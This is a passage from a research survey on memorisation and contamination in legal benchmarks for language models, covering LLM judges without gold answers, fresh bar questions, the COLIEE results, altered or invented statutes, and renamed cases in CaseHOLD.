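| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
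| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The essays have never been public, so the judges are unlikely to have seen them in training. Even so, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached agreement of almost 0.6 with neither the rubric nor the solution. This suggests that a judge can agree fairly well with a human examiner without being given the gold answer or having memorised it. The evidence is limited to 16 essays on one case. In criminal law, GPT-5 reached only 0.31 with neither input and 0.60 with both.

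Removing the rubric did more harm than removing the solution for most of the judges in the table, whereas in the Thai study removing the gold answer did more harm than removing the marking rules. These results are compatible because the inputs differ. The German rubrics list the points that earn marks in one particular case, so they contain part of the answer, while the Thai regulation is the same for every question. The studies also measure different kinds of agreement. The German result does not hold for every model, since in public law the rubric alone beat the solution alone for only 15 of the 27.

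Al Zubaer and colleagues say that performance improves steadily with more information, but GPT-5.1 did best with neither the rubric nor the solution and worst with both. The condition without either also left out the detailed marking instructions, so the gain from adding a rubric or a solution includes any gain from the instructions.

### When a reference makes judges harsher, or misleads them

Withholding the reference solution can also change how generously a model grades. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) covers two computer science exams. With all its inputs, a small Gemini model gave marks that were on average 1.78 points lower than the human graders'. Without the reference solution, its marks were on average 3.30 points higher than theirs, and its average error rose from 3.34 to 4.13 points. Removing the detailed breakdown of marks made little difference. A newer Gemini model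 was more accurate overall, but its average error also rose without the reference solution, from 1.23 to 1.63 points.

Alpha would not show such a shift if all the judges shared it. The Thai study would therefore be more informative if it reported each judge's average score without the gold answer, alongside the examiners' average score.

A reference can also make grading worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, judges given only a reference summary spotted errors no better than judges given neither the reference nor the original article.

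Law essays fall in between, because a question may have one accepted conclusion but several defensible ways to reach it. Nagl describes a judge that was given a reference solution when grading German case solutions. It disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results that students had reached by different reasoning. A judge might mark such essays more fairly without the gold answer, so a fall in agreement after an ablation does not always mean worse grading.

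### Giving a judge the wrong gold answer

A grading model may have the gold answer and make little use of it. Researchers in Poland had models write judgments for the qualifying exam of the country's public procurement appeals board. According to Nagl, the official committee failed all three judgments for fundamental errors, with marks between 8 and 37 out of 100. A grading model that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90. The researchers' own paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), also says the automatic marks differed substantially from the human ones.

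Replacing the gold answer with a wrong one can show whether a judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, did this with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. They told each judge to mark answers against the gold answer, but replaced it with either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong one. Each judge marked one answer that matched the replacement and one that matched the original.

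A judge that followed the new reference would get both right. One that relied entirely on its own knowledge would reject the matching answer and accept the original, and so score 0%. One that rejected everything would score 50%. These are the results for SciQ, a set of school science questions, with random replacements:

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a wrong reference |
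|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Plausible replacements lowered the judges' scores less. GPT-4o, for example, scored 77.1% with them. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the reference it had been given.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' own knowledge caused these errors. When they used a judge's own wrong answer as the reference, the accuracy loss almost disappeared. The loss was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which models probably know less well. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced the loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

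These questions have short factual answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to law essays. But the results affect how to interpret an ablation, because a judge that doesn't use the gold answer will give much the same marks without it, whether or not it has memorised anything. An experimenter should therefore check that the judge was using the gold answer before treating a small change in marks as a sign of memorisation.

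In the earlier example, the altered gold answer wrongly treats Ms Okafor's letter as in time. A judge that is given this answer but marks down candidates who agree with it could be applying section 12 or remembering the original gold answer. Altering the answer shows how far the judge depends on the answer supplied, but does not distinguish knowledge of the law from memory of the exam.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes controls that could make such tests more informative. For each case, the judges also mark the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. An experimenter could run the same controls but withhold the gold answer. If a judge still gave high marks to the right solution and low marks to a well-written solution to the wrong case, this would show that it could grade correctly, which agreement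 with other judges cannot establish.

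## New questions on published law

The gold answers in the Thai study were so recent that the judges are unlikely to have memorised them. Many evaluators apply the same reasoning to examinees. They set questions that did not exist when the model was trained, instead of removing part of an old exam and interpreting what the model can still do. EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025), a lawyer's informal test of chatbots, uses a bar essay question whose model answer was "too recent to be in generative AI training".

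### The argument from freshness

The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model can have memorised an exam item only if its training data contained the item or a close copy.
2. The examiners wrote the item after the model's training cutoff, or wrote it earlier and never published it.
3. Training data cannot contain a text that did not yet exist or that nobody had published.
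4. Therefore the model has not memorised the item.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because premise 1 covers close copies as well as the item itself, while the other two premises cover only the item. A close copy can be older than the item, since an examiner can write a "new" question by changing the names and figures in an old one. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no older text closely resembles the new item, which the item's date can't establish.

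New questions still rule out several kinds of memorisation. The model cannot have memorised the question, the letter of the right option or the text of the gold answer, including any error in that answer or odd division of the marks. A judge cannot have memorised the marks the examiners gave. Researchers can establish this without access to the training data or a detection method with unknown error rates.

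Even if an exam question is new, a model may have seen related material in training. Suppose the examiners write a new question on section 12 of the Sale of Goods Code. Mr Haddad takes delivery of a freezer on 3 May, discovers on 20 May that it does not freeze, and writes to reject it on 10 June. He is too late, because 38 days have passed since delivery and the limit is 30. A model might get this right because it has seen the question about Ms Okafor's boiler, which has the same fact pattern. It might have learned from other old questions on section 12, or from a commentary that explains how to count the days. If the exam is an essay, the model might have learned from published marking rules that examiners want candidates to cite the section and count the days.

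The boiler question is in effect a reworded copy of the freezer question, so a model that has seen the boiler question is contaminated, even though the freezer question is new. The commentary only makes a model familiar with the doctrine. Other old questions on section 12 fall between the two, depending on how closely they resemble the new one. Even those that aren't close copies may help. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of half a set of puzzles, it improved just as much on the other half.

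### The Thai questions

Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that their exam's timing rules out contamination by the questions and gold answers "by construction". They later concede that the Civil and Commercial Code and the marking regulation are public, and that "doctrinal-pattern contamination is plausible".

The three new questions deal with areas of law that, according to the paper, "bar candidates routinely encounter". The real exam is held twice a year and has ten questions on the Civil and Commercial Code each time. At that rate, twenty years of exams would contain 400 questions on the code, and it would be surprising if none of them resembled the new ones.

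Two of the questions also contain old dates. In Question 2, the company replaces its directors in February 2012. In Question 3, the chair of a shareholders' meeting on 4 April 2014 declares a dividend approved. Only 22 of the company's 100 shareholders attend, each with one share, so the meeting falls short of the required quarter of the capital, and a shareholder has one month to ask a court to annul the decision. An examiner writing for an exam in 2026 might pick such dates for no particular reason, but they would also be expected if the examiners had adapted questions from old papers or teaching materials. In describing how they controlled for contamination, the researchers don't mention searching for older questions with similar facts.

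The models' scores are consistent with this suspicion but are only weak evidence for it. On average, the eight models scored 0.80 marks more than the human candidates on Question 2 and 1.14 more on Question 3. On Question 1, which has no dates, they scored 0.86 less. The researchers suggest that Questions 2 and 3 reward more mechanical matching of doctrinal patterns. A model could have learned those patterns from earlier versions of the questions or from the code and its commentaries. With only three questions, the difference could also be due to chance.

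The researchers offer the judges' results without the gold answer as some reassurance about familiar patterns. But that experiment removed only the answers to the new questions, so it can't show whether the models had seen older questions on the same points. Searching past papers and preparation books for questions about former directors who buy goods in the company's name, or about meetings without a quorum, would be more informative. The examiners could also say where their facts came from.

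### Whether familiarity with the law is a fault

On one view, there is nothing wrong with a model passing an exam because it knows the law well. Licensing bodies set exams partly to test this knowledge, and nobody marks candidates down for studying textbooks and past papers. *JBE-QA* (2026), a dataset of true-or-false questions drawn from the Japanese bar exams of 2015 to 2024, was built to evaluate models' legal knowledge. Adjusting its scores to discount familiarity with legal doctrine would remove what the dataset is meant to measure.

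The opposing view is that familiarity matters because of what people conclude from a score. If a developer cites a bar exam score as evidence that its model can reason about law, the model may only have learned how such cases usually come out. The score is also a poor guide to how the model would handle a statute passed last month or a contract with unusual terms.

These positions concern different claims, so they conflict less than they appear to. A model's familiarity with the published law is no objection to the claim that it knows Thai company law as well as a candidate who passes, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the model can work out the effect of a rule that is new to it. Supporting the second claim requires a different kind of test, such as one that changes the legal rule.

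Even the first claim needs care, because the usual inference from an exam score assumes human limits on reading and memory. A candidate who has worked through fifty past papers still has to understand the law to cope with the next one. A model may have read every past paper and published solution, and it might answer many new questions by matching them to old ones. Its score would then predict its performance on the next exam fairly well, but would predict the quality of its advice to clients less well, because their problems probably resemble old exam questions less closely.

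### New bar questions in the COLIEE competition

If memorising particular questions raises a model's score, the score should fall on exams published after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems were an extreme example. For law exams, the closest equivalent comes from the Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE), in which research teams build systems for legal tasks. In Task 4, a system receives a statement from the Japanese bar exam and the relevant articles of the Civil Code, and must decide whether the articles make the statement true.

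Each year's test uses bar questions that are new to the competition, but candidates have already sat the exam (the 2023 competition used the 2022 paper). A recent enough model could therefore have trained on it. For 2024, COLIEE let teams use "any external data", asked them to list their datasets, and assumed that they would not use data containing the test answers. A team that used a commercial model had no way to know whether its developer had trained it on those answers.

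By 2026 the rules were much stricter. Teams could use only open models released before a set date, a rule that *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes as a measure against leakage of the test data. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) gives the date as 15 July 2025. The organisers released the Task 4 test data on 3 March 2026, as announced in *COLIEE2026 Call for Participation* (Satoh, 2026).

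A model's release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff its developer reports, because a model cannot have trained on anything that appeared after its release. A team can download an open model and keep it unchanged, so that later updates don't add newer material. Using the release date protects the test from memorisation only if the exam paper appeared after that date.

Both teams also ran their systems on papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020, which had been public for years when the models were trained. The fifth column of the table gives the combined result on the 258 questions in these old papers, and the last column gives the result on the 82 new questions.

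| System | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | All old papers | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshehri and colleagues, combined vote of several models | 94.0% | 88.2% | 98.8% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Ngo and colleagues, prompt with solved examples | 80.6% | 79.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 87.8% |
| Ngo and colleagues, prompt chosen by difficulty | 91.0% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| Ngo and colleagues, strict step-by-step prompt | 77.6% | 78.2% | 90.1% | 81.8% | 50.0% |

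The system built by Alshehri and colleagues won the task and scored 3.3 points higher on the new questions than on the old ones, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. This is some evidence against a large benefit from memory, especially as the team had used the old papers to choose which models to combine, which tends to raise the score on those papers. If the old and new papers were equally hard, the result would be compatible with no benefit from memory, or with a benefit of up to about 2 points on the old papers.

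The exam papers were probably not equally hard. The same system scored 10.6 points more on the 2020 paper than on the 2019 one, even though both were public before the models were trained. If the new paper was as easy as the 2020 one, its easiness could hide a real benefit from having seen the old questions. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for memorisation to raise them.

A lower score on new questions does not necessarily mean that a model had memorised the old papers. Among the three systems entered by Ngo and colleagues, the step-by-step system and the system with solved examples both used DeepSeek-V3, so they shared the same training data. On the new questions, the step-by-step system's score fell by almost 32 points, while the other system's rose by 5. Contamination is unlikely to explain this difference.

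The team suspects that the strict instructions made the model default to "incorrect". The score fits that explanation, because 41 of the 82 statements were false and a system that rejected every statement would score exactly 50%. The system that chose its prompt by difficulty sent the harder questions to the same strict prompt, which probably explains its smaller fall.

Alshehri and colleagues also trained models on old material from the competition, using up to 10,525 labelled examples. The best of these scored 77.3% on the three old papers, compared with 84.9% for the best single model without such training. This suggests that practice on related questions does not guarantee a high score, but it is weak evidence about what large models gain from old questions, because the trained model was far smaller than the one it was compared with.

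### Other things that change with the date

Difficulty is the easiest confound to correct, either by comparing the model's results with those of the people who sat each exam paper or by testing an older model trained before either paper was published. Suppose a model whose training cutoff falls between two papers scores 90% on the earlier one and 80% on the later one, while the older model scores 80% and 74%. Differences in difficulty would account for about 6 points of the newer model's 10-point fall, leaving 4 that memory might explain. With 200 questions on each paper, the standard error of that estimate could be as high as 5 points, so even a well-designed comparison may reveal little about memorisation.

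The comparison also needs old and new questions in the same format. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which presents a model specialised in Japanese law, also reports results for two Japanese reasoning models. They did best on single true-or-false statements from *JBE-QA*, whose questions date from 2024 or earlier. On the 2026 bar exam they scored 92 and 82 points out of 175 and failed, while Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model with the same access to legal texts, passed with 101. These results do not establish that the Japanese models had memorised the old exams, because the format differed as well as the date. Judging one statement at a time is a different task from sitting a full paper, and the researchers observe that long reasoning helps with single statements.

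A reported training cutoff can be misleading. A developer may give the cutoff for the main training data but add newer text in later stages, or update a commercial model without changing its name. An exam published a few weeks before the cutoff may hardly appear in the data because people had only just begun to discuss it. Unpublished exams may also leak into training data. OpenAI lists users' conversations among its sources, so a later model could be trained on a question that a candidate or examiner pasted into a chatbot.

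The law can change too. Suppose that after a model's training cutoff, the legislature extends the period in section 12 from 30 to 60 days. The model will get new questions on section 12 wrong, and its score will fall even if it never saw a past exam paper. Supplying the current articles, as COLIEE does in Task 4, should remove most of this problem, but models do not always rely only on the supplied text. Alshehri and colleagues examined the reasoning of five models on 965 past questions. In 19.3% of the cases that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, it referred to articles of the Civil Code that were not in the prompt. A model that uses remembered articles could apply a repealed version of the law even when the prompt contains the new one.

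Web search can raise a model's scores on new exam papers, even if its training ended before they were written, because it can find the questions and answers once a board or preparation company posts them. The Thai candidates had no search or other tools, so this could not have affected their results. With search on, the newest paper may be the least secure, so an evaluator testing a commercial chatbot needs to confirm that search is off.

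### Newly written cases about familiar rules

Writing new items to match old ones avoids some of these problems, because both sets can cover the same rules in the same format. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan did this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025), using vignettes about people who may have broken a rule.

An earlier experiment had used four rules, including a ban on dogs in a restaurant and a ban on vehicles in a park. In each case, a person broke a rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. For example, someone who brought a guide dog into a restaurant that had banned dogs because of noise broke only the wording, while someone who brought a badly behaved monkey broke only the purpose. The researchers wrote a matching set in which, for instance, the guide dog became a service dog and the monkey became a squawking parrot.

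They showed either the old or the new set of vignettes to 115 people and to repeated runs of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B). Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule. The new vignettes went online only after May 2024, the latest training cutoff among the models.

Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model in both sets of vignettes. The effect of breaking the wording was slightly weaker in the new set, which nobody had predicted. For people, it fell from 3.08 points in the old vignettes to 2.78 in the new ones. It also fell for all four models, from a range of 3.08–4.2 to 2.62–3.54. A model that was only repeating published ratings would have had none to repeat for the new vignettes, and there would be no obvious reason for its ratings to shift as people's did.

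Nunes and colleagues conclude that rote memorisation alone cannot explain the results. Their evidence supports this, but it is much weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar rules. The new vignettes keep the old rules and structure, so they are close to being reworded copies, and one of those rules, a ban on vehicles in a park, is a stock example in legal philosophy. A model could have learned how people judge such cases from the original vignettes and the discussion around them, then applied the same pattern to the new ones. The study also measured agreement with ordinary people's judgements, whereas a bar exam question has an official answer.

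Another of their experiments used timing instructions to test for memory. In the earlier research, people gave more weight to a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds, and more to its wording when they had to wait fifteen seconds. The researchers gave models similar instructions, although these did not change how long the models could process a question. A model that had memorised the published findings might reproduce the human pattern anyway.

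GPT-4o and Llama showed no such effect. Gemini reproduced half of the pattern. When someone had broken only a rule's wording, it classed the rule as broken in 54% of cases under time pressure and 70% with a delay, but the rate hardly changed when someone had broken only the rule's purpose. In a later run, the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced both halves. It could have memorised the published results or inferred how a hurried person would answer.

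The researchers' own vignettes were online by the time they tested newer models, and they acknowledge that they could no longer claim the set was new. The Thai exam is now public too, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues have published the questions, the gold answers, all 150 essays, the examiners' scores and more than a thousand of their comments. A model trained on that release could have memorised both the exam answers and the marks it would be asked to give when judging the essays.

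## Changing the legal rule, the facts or the case names

A new question about existing law cannot show whether a model used the law in the prompt or remembered it, because both lead to the same answer. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the law in the prompt, for example from a 30-day limit to a 60-day one.

*LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for testing models, treats recalling a rule and reaching a conclusion from it as separate skills. Some experiments remove the rule so the model has to recall it, while others change the rule so that recalling the original leads to a wrong answer.

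### Taking the governing text away

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested GPT-3 on SARA, the set of tax problems used in the contamination quiz. GPT-3 had to decide whether each of 100 statements followed from the facts and the tax code. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers tried five kinds of prompt, each with and without the relevant sections of the code.

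| Prompt | Correct with the statute | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 71% | 38% |
| No solved examples, "think step by step" | 65% | 49% |
| Four solved examples | 48% | 53% |
| Four solved examples, "think step by step" | 60% | 48% |
| Ten solved examples with reasoning | 57% | 57% |

GPT-3 averaged 60% with the statute and 49% without it, so there is little sign that it had memorised the answers. Its training data evidently included the law, though, because it gave the right title and section number for eight of the nine sections that SARA uses when the researchers showed it the text. But when they asked it to recite 530 sections of the US Code by number, it never reproduced one exactly.

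This matters because SARA's questions refer to the law by number. Answering one question without the statute, GPT-3 wrote that section 152(d)(2)(A) covers brothers and sisters, who are in subparagraph (B). It could roughly reproduce the section's contents but could not match them to the right numbers. It might have reproduced more of the law if the question had described the rule in words.

Current models can do far more without the governing text. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one clause from each of three real contracts. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to choose which of four versions matched what the parties had agreed. A contract governs a dispute much as a statute does, although these are not exam items. The models were right 88% of the time with the rest of the contract and 68% with only its title. Since guessing would score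 25%, the retained share is (68 − 25) / (88 − 25), or about 0.68.

The effect varied widely between the contracts in that average. Removing the text did not reduce accuracy on a bottle supply agreement or a lawyer's fee agreement, but accuracy on an artist's contract fell almost to chance. The first two deals were apparently ordinary enough for the models to guess their terms.

The models might also just have been good at multiple-choice questions. To check this, Arbel and Hoffman collected agreements that companies had recently filed with the US securities regulator, and asked the models a yes-or-no question about who should win a dispute over a hidden clause. In a first set of 60 agreements, the models were right 76% of the time when given only a description of the dispute, and 82% when also given the agreement. Guessing would give 50%, so knowing how such deals usually work was nearly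 as useful as having the document.

### Statutes made of invented words

A model cannot recall a law that the experimenter has invented. Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates short statutes about things that do not exist. In one of them, a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse, and a parkinse is any portle or any frestes. When asked whether the subsection that defines a soultratessly applies to Alexis, who is a portle, GPT-3 wrongly answered that it does.

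GPT-3 answered 78% of the simplest questions of this kind correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to between 66% and 69% when each term had four alternatives instead of two. In one set of runs, 2,204 of its 2,272 errors consisted of applying a provision that did not apply.

The rest of the experiment suggests that GPT-3 could apply law it did not already know. When the researchers put two solved questions in the prompt, accuracy on the simplest statutes rose from 78% to 100%. The solved questions contained no outside law and only showed the model how to approach the task, so unfamiliar law cannot have been the main obstacle. The legal format was not the obstacle either, because GPT-3 did equally well (73%) when the same definitions appeared as numbered sentences. With more complex statutes, it reached only 81% even with the two solved questions.

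If a test uses an invented statute, the model can't have seen the questions in training or already know the rule. But the results can't show how much either advantage helps with real law, because a rule about made-up things called "portles" differs from a tax statute in many ways besides being new.

### Majority, minority and hypothetical rules

US states often give different answers to the same legal question. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker use these differences to vary how familiar the legal rule is while keeping the facts the same. They chose damages, hearsay, and noncompete agreements, which stop employees from going to work for a competitor. In each area of law, they tested a majority rule that most states follow, a minority rule that few follow, and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted.

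Doyle and Tucker prompted the model to act "as a legal expert answering a legal reasoning exam question" and gave it one of the three rules and one of 8 to 12 fact patterns for that area. The fact patterns were straightforward and designed so that the choice of rule changed the outcome. Since the rule was in the prompt, a model that simply applied it should have done about equally well on all three kinds of rule.

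Models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical rules. Doyle and Tucker conclude that performance on legal tasks may depend on how closely a task resembles the training data. They also conclude that benchmarks built from common legal materials probably overstate models' ability to reason about law.

In Doyle and Tucker's experiment, models did better on the hypothetical rules, which no state has adopted, than on some rules that a few states have adopted. This is the most informative part of the result, because the training data should contain almost nothing about the hypothetical rules. If models did better on a rule simply because they had read more about it, those rules should have come last. Exposure probably does matter when a model has to recall the law, which the models in this experiment did not have to do. *Place Matters* (2025), which compares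 how often models invent legal information about three places, suggests that they may make more mistakes about places whose law appears less often in the training data.

Doyle and Tucker suggest that the more common rule interferes with the uncommon one. Suppose most states give buyers 30 days to reject defective goods, a few give 60 and none give 45. If Ms Okafor writes to the seller 35 days after delivery, she is late under the 30-day rule but in time under the other two. A model that saw the 30-day rule more often in training may apply it even when the prompt gives a different rule.

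This alone would make the 45-day rule as difficult as the 60-day one. To explain why minority rules were harder, the common rule has to interfere more with them than with hypothetical rules. It may do so because textbooks and judgments tend to discuss a minority rule alongside the majority rule it departs from. The 60-day rule might therefore lead a model to recall the 30-day rule, while the 45-day rule has no such association. That would produce the observed order, but the experiment did not test it directly.

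The question format could also produce this order. If a question has only two possible outcomes, at least two of the three rules must lead to the same one. A model that ignored the prompt and always applied the majority rule would get every majority question right. It would get a minority question wrong whenever the two rules disagreed, and a hypothetical question right whenever the invented rule agreed with the majority rule. Its score on hypothetical questions would then fall in the middle, even if hypothetical rules were no easier to apply than minority ones. Real minority rules may also be more complicated than invented ones. With 8 to 12 fact patterns in each area, a single answer moves a model's score in that area by 8 to 12 points.

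Arbel and Hoffman found a similar gap between usual and unusual terms in 119 contracts, most filed in 2026. Models recovered 93.6% of hidden clauses that followed the usual market or legal practice, but only 59.8% of those that reversed it. Memory of the contracts is unlikely to matter much, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had a training cutoff of August 2025, did about as well on the 112 contracts filed after that date as on the whole set. A language model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the exact figures are uncertain. The comparison with state law is also loose, because Doyle and Tucker's models were given the unusual rule, whereas Arbel and Hoffman's had to guess hidden clauses, and unusual clauses are harder for anyone to guess.

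*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* offers a closer parallel. Co and Konuganti used a chess variant in which every capture also destroys the neighbouring pieces, and picked 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a serious blunder in the variant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under the variant's rules as under ordinary rules, and longer reasoning reduced the difference. Habits from ordinary chess do the most damage in these positions, so the results show that familiar rules can interfere but don't measure how often they would in a typical game.

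### Tax problems with new rules and new facts

Kordjamshidi and colleagues altered problems from SARA, which includes a version of its statutes and cases in a logic programming language. They had GPT-5.2 change numbers in the rules, in both the text and the program, and then ran the program to get the right answers under the new law. They checked the new rules by hand. They also changed numbers in the facts by up to 30% and made versions with both changes. For statements that needed no arithmetic, they only paraphrased the facts.

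An invented tax shows what each change can detect. Suppose everyone may deduct $6,000 from their income, and then pays 15% on the first $20,000 of what is left and 25% on the rest. Alice earns $46,000, so her taxable income is $40,000 and she owes $3,000 + $5,000 = $8,000. The new rule raises the deduction to $8,000 and applies the 15% rate to only the first $18,000. Her taxable income is then $38,000, and she owes $2,700 + $5,000 = $7,700. In the version with new facts, she earns $55,200.

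| Version | Correct tax | Tax recalled from the original problem | Tax under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| New rule | $7,700 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| New income | $10,300 | $8,000 | $10,300 |
| Both | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,300 |

If only the rule changes, a model that answers $8,000 may have memorised the problem or may know the old tax law. If only the income changes, a model that knows the old law gets the right answer, but one that repeats the memorised figure doesn't. If both change, a wrong answer of $8,000 suggests that the model remembers the problem, while $10,300 suggests that it remembers the old law. Counting how often each wrong answer appears would distinguish the two kinds of memory better than measuring accuracy.

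The prompt included the statutes and an instruction to treat them as complete "even if it differs from your own knowledge". These are the percentages the models got right when they answered directly. The statements are the 100 that need arithmetic, and a calculation counts as right only if the figure is exact.

| Model | Statements: original | New rules | New facts | Both | Calculations: original | New rules | New facts | Both |
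|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 84 | 86 | 75 | 81 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 76 | 74 |
| o1 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 72 | 70 | 65 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 85 | 84 | 82 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 84 | 85 | 73 | 82 | 77 | 72 | 66 |
| o4-mini | 97 | 85 | 85 | 79 | 59 | 65 | 47 | 43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 | 73 | 68 | 65 | 62 |
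| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 84 | 86 | 71 | 73 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 84 | 83 | 85 | 49 | 30 | 51 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 80 | 76 | 81 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 42 | 49 | 38 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Paraphrasing barely changed average accuracy, which went from 88.8% to 88.2%. On the statements with arithmetic, changing either the rules or the facts lowered average accuracy by about 10 points, and changing both lowered it by 15. Kordjamshidi and colleagues take this as evidence that models partly rely on memorisation. They point out that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which had the lowest contamination estimates in the quiz, were less affected than the other models.

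Some of the results fit the memorisation explanation badly. Nine models scored between 95% and 99% on the original statements and between 83% and 85% under the new rules. The quiz estimates of their exposure differed widely (at least 47% for GPT-5.1 and 90% for Gemini 3 Pro), yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 13 points for GPT-5.1 and 15 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the original scores had depended on memory, the more exposed models should have lost clearly more. A shared ceiling near 85% would also appear if about 15 of the altered statements were faulty or unusually hard.

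The calculations are a better test of memorised answers than the true-or-false statements. A model can get half of the statements right by guessing, but it is very unlikely to guess an exact tax bill, and a memorised figure is wrong wherever the new rules change the amount owed. Average accuracy fell only from 58% to 56% under the new rules, and three models improved. Claude Opus 4 is the main exception, with a fall of 19 points. Few of the original right answers can have been memorised figures, unless the new rules left most of the tax bills unchanged.

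With both changes, GPT-5 scored 73% on the statements and 74% on the calculations, while GPT-4.1 scored 84% and 32%. These results are stranger, because it is hard to see why memory would mislead GPT-5 about whether a statement is true but barely affect its calculations. Some altered texts may not quite match the program that produced the answers. A model that calculates carefully would then reject a statement marked true in the answer key, while a less careful one might accept it.

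When the models only translated the facts and the program applied the rules, average accuracy on the statements was between 92% and 95% in every version. This shows that models can translate the altered facts reliably. The test can't reveal a mismatch between the text and the program, because the same program produced the answer key. A tax lawyer could determine whether there is a mismatch by checking the statements that the strongest models all missed.

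The way the sets were built may also have made them harder or easier. In the versions with new facts, the false statements were only about 1% to 5% away from the correct amount, so a small arithmetic error could make one look true. In the version with only new rules, the statements kept their original figures, so a true statement such as "Alice owes $8,000" became false, while most false statements stayed false. The share of false statements therefore probably rose, which would help any model that tends to answer "false". This could partly explain why the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o held steady.

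Changing only the numbers also keeps the steps of each problem the same. A model that had memorised the method from a worked solution could apply it to the new numbers, and its score would not fall.

### Invented case names

In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) altered details in CaseHOLD that should not affect the answer. CaseHOLD has 5,314 test items taken from US judicial opinions. Each item is a passage that cites an earlier case, with the summary of what that case decided (its holding) removed. The model must pick the missing holding from five options. The opinions are public, so a model might recognise the name of the cited case and remember what it decided.

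Arvin had GPT-4o mini replace the names, dates, page numbers and courts in the citations with invented ones. *Harmon v. OKI Systems*, for example, became *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.* Macro F1, a score that averages performance over the five answer letters, fell from 0.744 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gave the same answer as before on 88% of the items.

If macro F1 behaves roughly like accuracy here, a fall of 1.6 points over this many items is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real. But it is small, which is good evidence that the model did not depend much on recognising case names. Some of the fall may be unrelated to memory, because a citation shows which court decided a case and when, and some of the invented ones are incoherent. For example, *Taylor v. XYZ Corp.* appears to be a federal decision from 2001, but its citation places it in a series of state court reports.

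The test is much weaker evidence of whether the model had memorised the passages. The edits changed only about 10% of the typical prompt and left the legal discussion almost word for word the same. In the *Harmon* passage, that discussion still named the federal statute the court was interpreting. Longer stretches of original text make recall more likely, so a model that had seen the opinion would still have plenty of unchanged text to prompt recall.

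The five options and the right answer also stayed the same, so a model that had memorised the wording of the right holding could choose it without looking at the case names. Arvin calls the result inconclusive but reassuring, and it is reassuring on the narrow point about names. To test memory of the passage, an experimenter would have to change the reasoning so that a different holding became correct.

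The 12% of answers that did change are also hard to interpret, because models sometimes switch answers after trivial edits. A second run that kept the real case names but made equally large changes to unimportant words would show how many switches to expect from editing alone.

### What removal and alteration can each detect

Arbel and Hoffman tested models with the same three contracts removed in one test and altered in another. For the altered versions, they reversed each deal so that terms favouring the buyer now favoured the seller, but kept the questions and options the same. Accuracy was 88% with the original contracts, 68% with only the title and 60% with the altered versions.

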